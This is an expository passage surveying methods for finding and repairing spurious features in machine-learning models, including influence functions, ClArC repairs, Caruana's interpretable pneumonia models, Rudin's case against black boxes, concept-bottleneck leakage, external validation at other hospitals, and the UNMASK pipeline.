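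It also produced odd concepts, including "sneezing" for dogs and "beep" for applause. Bolaños and colleagues trace the beep to background music that their method had cut into fragments, and conclude that they discovered an unplanned shortcut. That seems premature, since they did not test whether the classifier did worse without the music.

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* applies OSCAR's comparison of three models to individual images. The method produces two maps for each image, one of the regions linked to the suspected attribute and one of the regions linked to the task, and looks for patterns that recur across these pairs. In one test, the audited model had learned to recognise blond hair from photographs that included few blond men. Of the ten images that best matched one pattern, nine showed men, eight showed blond people, and the model had misclassified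 nine.

Such patterns can help an auditor decide where to look. The researchers measured each pattern's error rate on half of the test images and used those rates to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest fifth contained well over a fifth of the errors. Like OSCAR, the method cannot discover an attribute the auditor doesn't already suspect. The researchers therefore suggest first using other methods to find groups of images with many errors, then testing the attributes those groups share.

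### Tracing a feature to the training images

Developers who want to correct the data also need to know where the model learned the feature. A training-point ranking addresses this, and one way to compute it is with *influence functions*. These estimate how a model's error on a test image would change if developers removed one training image and retrained, without actually retraining. For a model trained on n images,

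change in test error ≈ (1/n) × g(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(train)

Here g(test) and g(train) are the gradients of the error on each image with respect to the model's internal parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. A positive result means that removing the training image would increase the error on the test image, so the training image helped. For a network with a million parameters, H has a trillion entries, so the calculation takes a great deal of computing power.

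If the ranking for a tagged patient lists other tagged sick patients, it is unclear whether the tag or the disease made their X-rays influential, because the X-rays show both. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, try to resolve this ambiguity by locating the influential region inside each training image. They replace the influence function with the cosine of the angle between g(test) and g(train), which takes less computation. This score is positive if a small adjustment to the model that reduces the error on the training image would also reduce it on the test image. They then calculate how much the score would change if each pixel of the training image changed slightly, and plot the results as a heatmap.

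One of Bacha and George's training photographs contained both a person and a dog. The heatmap highlighted the person in that photograph when the test image showed a person, and the dog when the test image showed a dog. They report that the method also revealed shortcuts based on small image patches, which conventional attribution methods missed. For the tagged patient, the method should show whether the model had learned from the tags or the lungs.

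### Repairing the model

Developers could crop a hospital tag out of the training images and retrain, but this would not work for a colour cast. *Class artifact compensation* (ClArC) methods work on the trained network instead. A developer first sorts some images by whether the spurious feature is present, either by hand or with SpRAy. ClArC methods then use these images to calculate a concept vector, the direction in which the network's internal signals shift when the feature is present.

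*Projective ClArC* inserts a step into the network that makes every image look, along this direction, like an average image without the feature:

a′ = a − v vᵀ(a − z)

where a is the list of signals for an image, v is the concept vector (scaled to length 1), and z is the average list for images without the feature. Suppose a network has two signals, one for the tag and one for the lungs, and a tagged healthy patient scores 9 and 1. If patients without a tag average 2 on the tag signal, the step changes (9, 1) to (2, 1), and the rest of the network treats the patient as untagged. This works neatly because the two signals are separate. If the concept vector also pointed partly towards disease, the step would erase some evidence of disease as well.

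*Right-reason ClArC* retrains the network with a penalty that grows with the square of the output's sensitivity to movement along the concept vector. The penalty disappears only when the network stops responding to the feature.

*Counterfactual knowledge distillation* adds new training images and doesn't require anyone to sort the old ones. An image generator makes small, realistic changes to a training image until the model's classification changes. A teacher, normally a human expert, then classifies the altered image. For example, the generator might erase the tag from a sick patient's X-ray, causing the tag model to classify it as healthy. A radiologist would see that the lungs still show disease, so the method would add the altered X-ray to the training data, labelled "sick". If the generator had instead removed the signs of disease, the radiologist would agree that the patient now looked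 healthy, and the method would discard the image. The first hospital had only five X-rays of sick patients without a tag. This procedure could supply many more, and it can work even if the original data contain none.

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* tests a repair that needs no retraining. The repair weakens the network's signals from regions linked to the suspected attribute and strengthens those from regions linked to the task. In one type of network, five rounds of the repair reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups by 20.3 percentage points for chest X-rays, where the attribute was the patient's sex. The gap fell by only about 6.5 points for tissue and skin images, whose sources differed in properties such as staining and colour that are not confined to one region.

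### Comparing the repairs

Delzer and Bender compared the two ClArC methods and counterfactual knowledge distillation with two repairs that do not use explanations. *Deep feature reweighting* retrains only the network's last layer, on a small set with equally many examples from each group. *Group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation) retrains the whole network, giving most weight to the groups where it performs worst.

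They used five image collections. In the first, which consisted of synthetic squares, the spurious feature was the brightness of the background. Two consisted of photographs of celebrities. In one of these, a watermark's opacity predicted smiling, and in the other, gender predicted blond hair. In images of lymph-node tissue, a colour difference between two hospitals predicted cancer, and in images of ovarian follicles, size predicted maturity. They made two versions of every collection except the follicles, making nine datasets in total. In the version with the stronger correlation, the spurious feature predicted the correct label in 98% of the images. Apart from the follicles, each dataset had 800 training images and 200 validation images (used to choose between versions of a model), so the smallest groups in the stronger version had eight training images and two validation images.

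The main measure was *average group accuracy*, the mean of the accuracies on the four combinations of class and spurious feature. A model that uses only the spurious feature scores about 50%. On the tissue dataset with the stronger spurious correlation, the unrepaired network classified 99% of the validation images correctly but had an average group accuracy of 55.3%.

The table gives the mean of this measure across datasets, calculated from Delzer and Bender's results. "True labels" means they told the method which images had the spurious feature. "SpRAy labels" means the method relied instead on groups found with SpRAy, which were usable for only five of the nine datasets.

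| Repair | Nine datasets, true labels | Five datasets, true labels | Same five, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 68.8% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| Projective ClArC | 75.2% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| Right-reason ClArC | 78.9% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation (uses no labels) | 84.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

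Counterfactual knowledge distillation had the best score on six of the nine datasets. On the smiling dataset with the weaker correlation, it raised worst-group accuracy from 1.0% to 84.4%. But on the tissue dataset with the weaker correlation, it left average group accuracy at 75.4% and reduced worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Deep feature reweighting raised the average on that dataset to 81.8%. Delzer and Bender looked at the altered tissue images and could not tell what had gone wrong.

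The comparison probably overstates the advantage of counterfactual knowledge distillation. Bender helped to develop the method, and the teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, which a developer with a biased dataset would not have. A human teacher would have had to judge four altered versions of each of 1,000 images. Deep feature reweighting works best on images that the network has not seen. Delzer and Bender gave it training images to keep the comparison equal, but the network had already memorised most of them, which left little to correct. They acknowledge that this probably weakened the method. The smallest groups had only two validation images, so the choice of the final version of each model also depended heavily on luck.

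The results for SpRAy are more damaging to the case for bulk auditing. SpRAy separated the synthetic squares almost perfectly, but found no usable groups for gender in either blond-hair dataset. On the smiling dataset with the stronger correlation, it picked out 30 unsmiling faces as having a bold watermark, but only six of them did. This was a harder test than the horse photographs because every face had a watermark, with only its opacity varying, and the smallest groups made up 1% of the images.

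Some of these failures may have been useful findings. In one tissue dataset, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that appeared only on healthy tissue, and in the blond-hair datasets it often grouped them by background colour. Delzer and Bender had not planned either correlation and had no labels to investigate them with, but an auditor with no particular feature in mind would want to know about both.

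The sorting also took more human judgement than one might expect. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender plotted the heatmaps' coordinates and drew the group boundaries by hand, after trying many settings. They knew which feature they were looking for, and doubt that someone who didn't could have found the same groups.

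## The case for models that people can read directly

A developer who sees nothing suspicious in a post hoc explanation can't tell whether the model is sound or the explanation is unfaithful. The computer scientists Rich Caruana and Cynthia Rudin argue that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions to avoid this uncertainty. If a model consists of the single rule "a patient with a tag is sick", anyone who reads it can see that it relies on the tag.

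### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, Caruana worked on a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for *logistic regression*, a simpler method that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The project also had a less accurate model made of rules that people could read. One of the rules it learned was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

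The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recounts their explanation. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. Hospitals usually admitted them at once, often directly to intensive care, and treated them aggressively. As a result, they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

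Caruana points out that this pattern would help an insurance company forecast its costs but would be dangerous in a model that decides whom to admit. The model might send patients with asthma home, depriving them of the care that had kept their death rate low. Accuracy tests might not reveal the problem, because the pattern improves predictions on held-out data and probably would at a second hospital, where doctors are also likely to treat asthmatic patients urgently. The pattern would stop holding only once the model changed who got that treatment.

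The researchers chose to use logistic regression on patients instead of the neural networks. They knew several ways to correct what a network had learned about asthma, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients, but they could not tell what else it had got wrong. For example, it might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant women also received more aggressive care. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

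Two decades later, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained a more accurate kind of interpretable model on data from 14,199 pneumonia patients. It again linked asthma to lower risk, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that patients with lung disease or past chest pain also got earlier and more aggressive care. The original project's rules had revealed only the asthma pattern, so a readable model trained alongside a *black box* (a model too complicated or too secret for people to read) is an unreliable guide to what the black box has learned.

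### One curve per feature

The newer model was a *generalized additive model*, which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values of the curves. To predict a probability of death p from features x₁, x₂ and so on, it uses

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where β₀ is a baseline and fⱼ is the curve for feature j. In logistic regression, every curve is a straight line. A popular modern version, the *explainable boosting machine*, builds each curve from many small decision trees, as *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) describes, so the curve can bend wherever the data require. Caruana and colleagues built their curves in much the same way. They also added ten terms that each depend on a pair of features, which a reader can view as a heatmap.

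The curve for age is flat until 50 and then rises. The table gives some of its values, and the last column converts them to probabilities of death for a patient whose other terms add up to zero, given that 10.86% of the patients in the data died.

| Age | Value of the curve | Probability of death |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 50 | −0.27 | 8.5% |
| 70 | 0 | 10.9% |
| 82 | +0.20 | 13.0% |
| 86 | +0.35 | 14.7% |

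Asthma has only two values, yes and no, so its "curve" is a pair of numbers, and the number for "yes" was negative. A developer can set this term to zero, or change it so that asthma raises the predicted risk, without altering the other curves.

Caruana warns that deleting asthma from the data before training would not solve the problem. The dataset also records wheezing, for example, and a model trained without asthma might give wheezing some of the same protective effect. He recommends keeping the troublesome feature during training, so that its effect is visible, and editing the model afterwards.

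This advice works best when the effect stays in one term, but a model can split an effect between correlated features or even give them opposite signs. Suppose the first hospital's records list both the tag and the X-ray machine, and machine B took all the tagged images and no others. The tag raises the log odds of disease by 2.94 (the logarithm of 19). A model could assign all 2.94 to the tag, or 1.47 each to the tag and the machine, or −1 to the tag and +3.94 to the machine. All three versions make identical predictions, but deleting the tag's term from the second would remove only half the effect, and a reader of the third would conclude that tags are a sign of health. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that adding or removing a correlated feature changes the other curves, and warn against reading the curves as causes.

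### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model in every case, developers could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and its users don't know which cases it gets wrong.

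This argument is weaker than it seems when the goal is to find spurious features, because an explanation can expose a hospital tag without reproducing the whole model. LIME's explanation of the tag model would be exactly right for a tagged patient, and a rough explanation of a more complicated model might still reveal the tag.

More seriously, an explanation can match a model's outputs and still name the wrong features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that used only those two could produce scores that race helps to predict. An auditor who makes this mistake will try to remove a feature that the model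 doesn't use.

Rudin also objects that heatmaps show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In one of her examples, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are nearly the same on the same photograph of a dog.

As an alternative to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, she offers three rules that a computer derived from data on Broward County, Florida:

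1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

For everyone else, the rules predict no arrest. Their error rates on the Broward County data were similar to those of COMPAS. The rules also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

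However, the comparison provides little evidence about learned models. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. The three rules show that courts may not need a secret score, but not that short rules can match the best machine learning.

Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, governments could forbid a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. The stronger rule would rarely apply if interpretable models were usually less accurate.

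### Does accuracy suffer?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. For tabular data, which come in rows and columns with meaningful headings, she says complex and simple methods often don't differ significantly in performance. Part of her reasoning concerns the *Rashomon set*, the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best. Data are finite, so many different models may fit them almost equally well, and a large and varied set of such models probably includes a simple one.

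This makes it plausible that accurate interpretable models exist, but it does not guarantee that anyone can find them or that any of them is free of spurious features. At the first hospital, the model that uses only the sign of disease scores well below the tag model, so the set would not include the model that is better for deployment.

Caruana and colleagues' results support Rudin's position. On the pneumonia data, their additive model had an AUC of 0.857, against 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.846 for random forests, both of which combine many decision trees. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a newer generation of additive models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as strong evidence against a general trade-off.

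Two recent comparisons that include explainable boosting machines support different conclusions. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found almost no difference between model types on one health survey. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets and rated them with the Elo system used to rank chess players. A gap of 400 points means the higher-rated model should win on about ten datasets for every one it loses.

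| Model | Score on the cardiovascular survey | TabArena rating after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.8430 | 1236 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8430 | 1409 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8439 | 1475 |

By these ratings, CatBoost should beat the explainable boosting machine on about 80% of datasets. The ratings reflect how often a method wins, not by how much, but the differences in error were not trivial. On average, the best method for each dataset had an error 15.0% lower than the explainable boosting machine's and 7.8% lower than CatBoost's. TabArena covers far more kinds of data than the survey does, so it is better evidence about the typical case, and it suggests that readability usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

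The loss in performance from using a readable model varies greatly with the dataset and the method. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored 0.701 on one dataset, close to XGBoost's 0.716. On another, it scored 0.358, while a decision tree scored 0.932 and XGBoost 0.974. Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification tasks. Dataset characteristics did not predict which method would do best either, so a developer has to try several. Methods that searched for especially simple models took much longer to train.

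Rudin has a good reply to benchmarks like TabArena, which compare models on fixed datasets. She argues that developers can read an interpretable model, correct the data and train again. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly. TabArena leaves out this kind of work on the features and any difference between the training data and deployment. On any held-out test, including TabArena's, a model can also score well by exploiting a spurious feature, as Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier did.

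### Images and concept bottlenecks

The argument is harder to apply to images. A curve for the brightness of one pixel would mean nothing to a radiologist, because the pixel may show lung in one X-ray and rib in the next. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later statement of Rudin's position, nevertheless claims that interpretable models can solve even the most difficult computer vision benchmarks.

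Rudin's own example is a network that compares parts of a new image with *prototypes*, which are parts of training images it has selected as typical of each class. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows it has seen. The weighted similarities determine the answer, so the explanation is part of the calculation. Rudin reports accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. If such a network used the hospital tag as a prototype, a radiologist could probably spot it. But the network also learns how to measure similarity, so it might match two patches of lung because of their sharpness, and a radiologist could not tell this from looking at the two patches.

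A *concept bottleneck model* uses named concepts instead. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines it as two functions in sequence:

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

One part of the model turns an image x into scores ĉ for concepts that people have chosen and labelled, such as "cloudy patch in the lung" or "enlarged heart". A second part calculates the diagnosis ŷ from those scores alone. Since "hospital tag" isn't one of those concepts, the model should be unable to use it.

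In practice, g can encode the tag in its score for another concept. Suppose that, for patients with a cloudy patch, g scores "cloudy patch" at 0.9 if the X-ray has a tag and 0.6 if it doesn't. Both scores mean "probably present", so checking the concepts reveals no error. But if f diagnoses disease only when the score exceeds 0.75, the tag decides the diagnosis for these patients. Researchers call this *leakage*. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model that classifies people as male or female encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Leakage doesn't lower accuracy, so it can be hard to detect.

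One way to detect it is to compare the predicted concepts with the true ones. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) says that a concept leaks information about the task when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true value of the concept, Ĉ is the model's score for it, Y is the correct answer, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A low result is not always reassuring. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs by the average size of this excess. The standard design scored 0.052 and the leakiest 0.108, while a third scored only 0.002. That third design predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so its concepts had little reason to leak, but they also don't explain its decisions.

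Rounding each concept score to 0 or 1 removes the difference between 0.9 and 0.6. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes such a design. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that leakage is weaker with binary concepts but still occurs. For instance, g could wrongly output 1 for a cloudy patch whenever a tag is present.

Stricter designs can also reduce accuracy. If the list of concepts omits something the diagnosis depends on, f has no legitimate way to use it. Some designs therefore give f direct access to part of the image, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that removing this access can make predictions substantially worse. But direct access can let in the hospital tag as well as unlisted signs of disease.

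### Recognising the fault

Even when every part of a model is visible, someone has to notice that a pattern is wrong. The asthma rule was easy to question because it contradicted common medical knowledge, but doctors had to explain it. Other patterns are less clear. The age curve in the pneumonia model jumps slightly at 67, and Caruana and colleagues could not say whether this came from retirement, a change of insurance, another variable or chance. The heart-rate curve is nearly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The researchers checked the data and found no recorded rates in that range, apparently because the hospitals had entered every normal rate as zero.

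A large model can also be hard to read in full. Their model for predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days had more than 4,000 terms, so for each of three patients they presented only the six terms that added most to that patient's risk. This is a sensible way to explain one prediction, but as a way to find faults it has the same weakness as inspecting a few heatmaps, because a bad term that matters only for other patients won't appear.

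Rudin is more confident. She cites Zech and colleagues' pneumonia detector, which had used the word "portable" in X-rays, a label for the type of machine. She writes that with an interpretable model "or even an explainable model", the issue would never have gone unnoticed. The case doesn't establish that such a model was needed, because Zech and colleagues noticed the problem while using a black box. By including explainable models, she also concedes that a post hoc explanation might have been enough.

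## The case for testing behaviour instead of explaining it

Zech and colleagues found the fault in their pneumonia detector by running it on X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of its training data. On one view, developers who want to learn whether a model depends on a feature should always change the feature, or the population, and measure what happens to the output. Pfungst did this when he fitted Hans with blinders. The result measures what the model does, so it can't be unfaithful in the way an explanation can.

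### Testing at another hospital

The simplest such test is *external validation*, which measures accuracy on data from a place that supplied none of the training data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

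A detector trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources, but 0.815 in Indiana. It also did worse on each source separately (0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH). The AUC compares pairs of sick and healthy patients. In the combined data, roughly three quarters of these pairs have a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients only by hospital would give an AUC of 0.861.

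To test whether the detector was exploiting this, they built five training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was divided between the two hospitals. Every set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on held-out data from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
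| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the hospital revealed about the diagnosis, the better the detector looked on held-out data and the worse it did in Indiana.

A second network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps showed that the technicians' metal tokens strongly influenced its output, but other parts of the image were also sufficient. In a typical NIH image, about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the tokens would not have solved the problem.

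How much an external test reveals depends on the outside site. Indiana had only 39 X-rays showing pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the score of 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. A detector trained only on NIH images scored 0.750 on held-out NIH images and 0.725 in Indiana, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At Mount Sinai it scored only 0.695. A developer who had tested it only in Indiana might have concluded that it worked everywhere. Zech and colleagues recommend testing at a variety of hospitals.

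Even testing at other hospitals would miss a cue that is present at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube. As Zech and colleagues point out, a model that detects tubes might pass those tests and then miss a collapsed lung in an untreated emergency patient. A developer would have to check the model's results separately for patients without tubes to expose this fault.

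### Accuracy in the worst group

Worst-group accuracy does this, as long as the developer groups the test cases by both the true answer and the suspected feature. The table shows the result for the two models at the first hospital, assuming the sign of disease is equally reliable with and without a tag.

| Group | Patients | Tag model | Sign model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, with tag | 95 | 100% | 80% |
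| Sick, without tag | 5 | 0% | 80% |
| Healthy, with tag | 5 | 0% | 80% |
| Healthy, without tag | 95 | 100% | 80% |
| **Average over all patients** | 200 | 95% | 80% |
| **Worst group** | | 0% | 80% |

The ranking of the two models reverses without any data from a second hospital.

However, two of the groups contain only five patients. A sound model that is right 80% of the time has about a 46% chance of scoring 60% or less in at least one of them by chance. Taking the lowest of several noisy scores makes a good model look worse than it is, so a developer needs many more of the rare cases than a random sample provides.

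Accuracy can be much lower in some groups than overall, even with a big dataset. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used about 269,000 examples to train a filter for toxic online comments. It classified 92.6% of test comments correctly, but only 59.0% in the worst of 16 groups. Each group combined a label, toxic or harmless, with one of eight identities that a comment might mention, such as Muslim or female.

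A low score in one group might mean that the filter relies on the identity words, or that comments in that group are harder to judge. A developer can separate these possibilities by changing only the identity words.

### Changing the feature

In an *intervention test*, the developer adds the suspected feature to an input or removes it, and compares the outputs. A developer could easily test the hospital tag this way by pasting it onto X-rays of healthy patients and counting how many diagnoses change. Researchers who deliberately train faulty models use similar edits to confirm that the models learned the planted feature.

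Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, ran such a test on the skin-cancer system that responded to surgeons' violet ink. The system was a neural network trained on more than 120,000 images. They photographed 130 moles and other lesions, drew on the skin beside each one with a surgical marker, and photographed them again. They also cropped the marked pictures to remove the ink. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

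| Images | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Benign lesions wrongly flagged (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Marked, then cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms. Because each lesion was tested with and without ink, differences between patients cannot explain the change. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common on melanomas in the training images, presumably because surgeons mark lesions they are worried about. Heatmaps also highlighted the ink, so the explanation method and the intervention identified the same spurious feature.

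The cropped images are harder to interpret because they produced fewer false alarms than the unmarked ones, which had no ink to remove. Cropping must therefore have changed something else that affected the model's decisions, such as the surrounding skin or the apparent size of the lesion. Any intervention can change more than the feature it targets, which is why DeGrave and colleagues compared their marker swaps with swaps of random patches.

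In a later experiment, Winkler and colleagues superimposed scale bars on images of lesions. According to an abstract republished by Physician's Weekly, the share of benign lesions that a network correctly identified as benign fell to between 0% and 43.9% with four of the bars.

### When nobody can edit the feature

A developer can't change the apparent age of a patient by editing one part of an X-ray, because age affects the whole image. Age may also be a legitimate guide to disease, so showing that a model uses it wouldn't prove the model faulty.

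*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) varies how much information about age a model encodes. It defines a shortcut by its consequences, as an effect of a sensitive attribute that makes a model less fair without making it considerably more accurate.

1. Build a network whose early layers feed two outputs, one predicting the disease and the other predicting the patient's age.
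2. During training, multiply the age output's influence on the shared layers by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes those layers encode age more strongly, and a negative one makes them discard it.
3. Train many versions with different factors. Brown and colleagues used 25 factors and trained five networks for each, making 125.
4. Measure how much each version encodes age by freezing the shared layers and training a simple predictor of age on top of them.
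5. Measure how unfair each version is, and check whether unfairness rises with the encoding of age.

The measure of unfairness was how quickly the true and false positive rates change with age. A value of s means performance changes by a factor of about e^(10s) per decade of life, so a value of 0.01 means a change of about 10.5%.

This method was tried on networks that detect fluid around the lungs in NIH X-rays. The table shows the rank correlation between the error in predicting age and unfairness. A negative value is the sign of a shortcut, because it means that versions that predicted age less accurately tended to be fairer.

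| Training data | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Original (patients with fluid about 3 years older on average) | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased (about 11 years older) | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced (ages matched) | 0.116 | 0.22 |

The biased and balanced datasets are the important check on the test, because Brown and colleagues had created or removed the correlation themselves. The test responded as it should. They also showed that finding age encoded in a network is weak evidence that its performance depends on age. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, performance varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data and 47% after training on biased data.

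In the data for a skin-disease model, acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than other patients, and the model was worse at recognising acne in older people. The correlation with age encoding was −0.177, with a p-value of 0.075. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause, and suggest other causes, such as acne looking different in older patients. The result is better read as inconclusive, because −0.177 is not far from the −0.224 that counted as a detection in the X-ray data, and significance depends partly on how many networks the researchers train.

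Only someone who can retrain the model can use this method, and they need demographic records, enough patients of every age, and versions of the model that differ widely in what they encode. The method shows whether a training procedure tends to produce a shortcut, but not how large the effect is in the model a hospital has bought.

### UNMASK

Ravuru and Srivastava automate the whole sequence for text, from guessing the features to testing them. Their main example is MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from 2018 and 2019, because earlier researchers had established which shortcuts each one uses.

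1. **Propose.** A larger language model, GPT-4o, reads batches of examples without their answers and suggests surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. This gave 625 candidates.
2. **Clean.** Another language model checks that the code matches the description, GPT-4o repairs it if necessary, and the program merges duplicates. This left 172.
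3. **Filter.** The program keeps patterns that are statistically associated with an answer in one part of the data and again in a part it had set aside. It then selected the ten with the best scores.
4. **Screen on conflicts.** The program collects pairs in which the pattern points to the wrong answer. For example, "The museum closed early" implies "The museum did not stay open late", although the second sentence contains "not". A model that treats negation as a sign of contradiction should wrongly answer "contradiction" more often on such pairs than on pairs without the pattern.
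5. **Edit.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the right answer. "The museum is never open on Mondays" might become "The museum is closed on Mondays". The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a separate language model, which isn't told the right answer, checks that it hasn't changed.
6. **Measure.** The pattern counts as verified if the edits lower the tested model's probability for the associated answer by more than three percentage points on average, and the drop is statistically significant.

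One run costs about $10 in language model fees. A human reviewer examined 100 accepted edits from the two main datasets and judged that 94 kept the right answer.

The edits verified nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Removing the overlap from pairs that shared more than two words had the largest effect, reducing the probability of "implies" by 15 points. Removing negations reduced the probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 points. Both shortcuts were already well known, and GPT-4o's training data probably included papers about them, so these results are only modest evidence that the method can find a feature nobody has described.

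The conflict screening rejected none of the ten patterns for either model, so only the edits determined which patterns passed. The only pattern to fail on both models was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It had the strongest association with its answer of any pattern, and Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as proof that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That conclusion is too confident, because they had only 27 usable pairs, which gave the test about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. The average drop was 7.4 points, almost the same as for negations.

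On the toxic comments, all ten selected patterns passed for both models. Six contained identity words, and together these covered six of the eight identities that human annotators had labelled, missing "male" and "female". Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns to form groups for deep feature reweighting, which raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% other researchers had reached with human labels.

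When several patterns occurred in one comment, GPT-4o usually removed them together, so the measured drop is an upper limit on the effect of each. The largest drop, about 67 points, came from patterns that included insults such as "idiot". An insult is reasonable evidence that a comment is toxic. The test can show that a model relies heavily on such words, but a person still has to decide whether it should.

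Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the method on film reviews, where words such as "awful" are legitimate evidence of a bad review. The method flagged none of the 13 patterns they could test, which they take as a sign that it spares legitimate features. But the edited reviews still had to express the same opinion, so the result may show only that BERT could recognise that opinion from the remaining words.

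### Where the suspicions come from

Each of these tests needs something a developer may lack. External validation needs diagnosed patients from other hospitals, and a poor score there doesn't identify the feature responsible. Worst-group accuracy, interventions and shortcut testing all require someone to name the feature first. A network could already tell X-rays from Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards apart without error, but Zech and colleagues learned only by looking through the images that the emergency department used a different make of scanner and that its X-rays were stored with black and white reversed. Nobody could have run an intervention on the reversed colours before noticing them.

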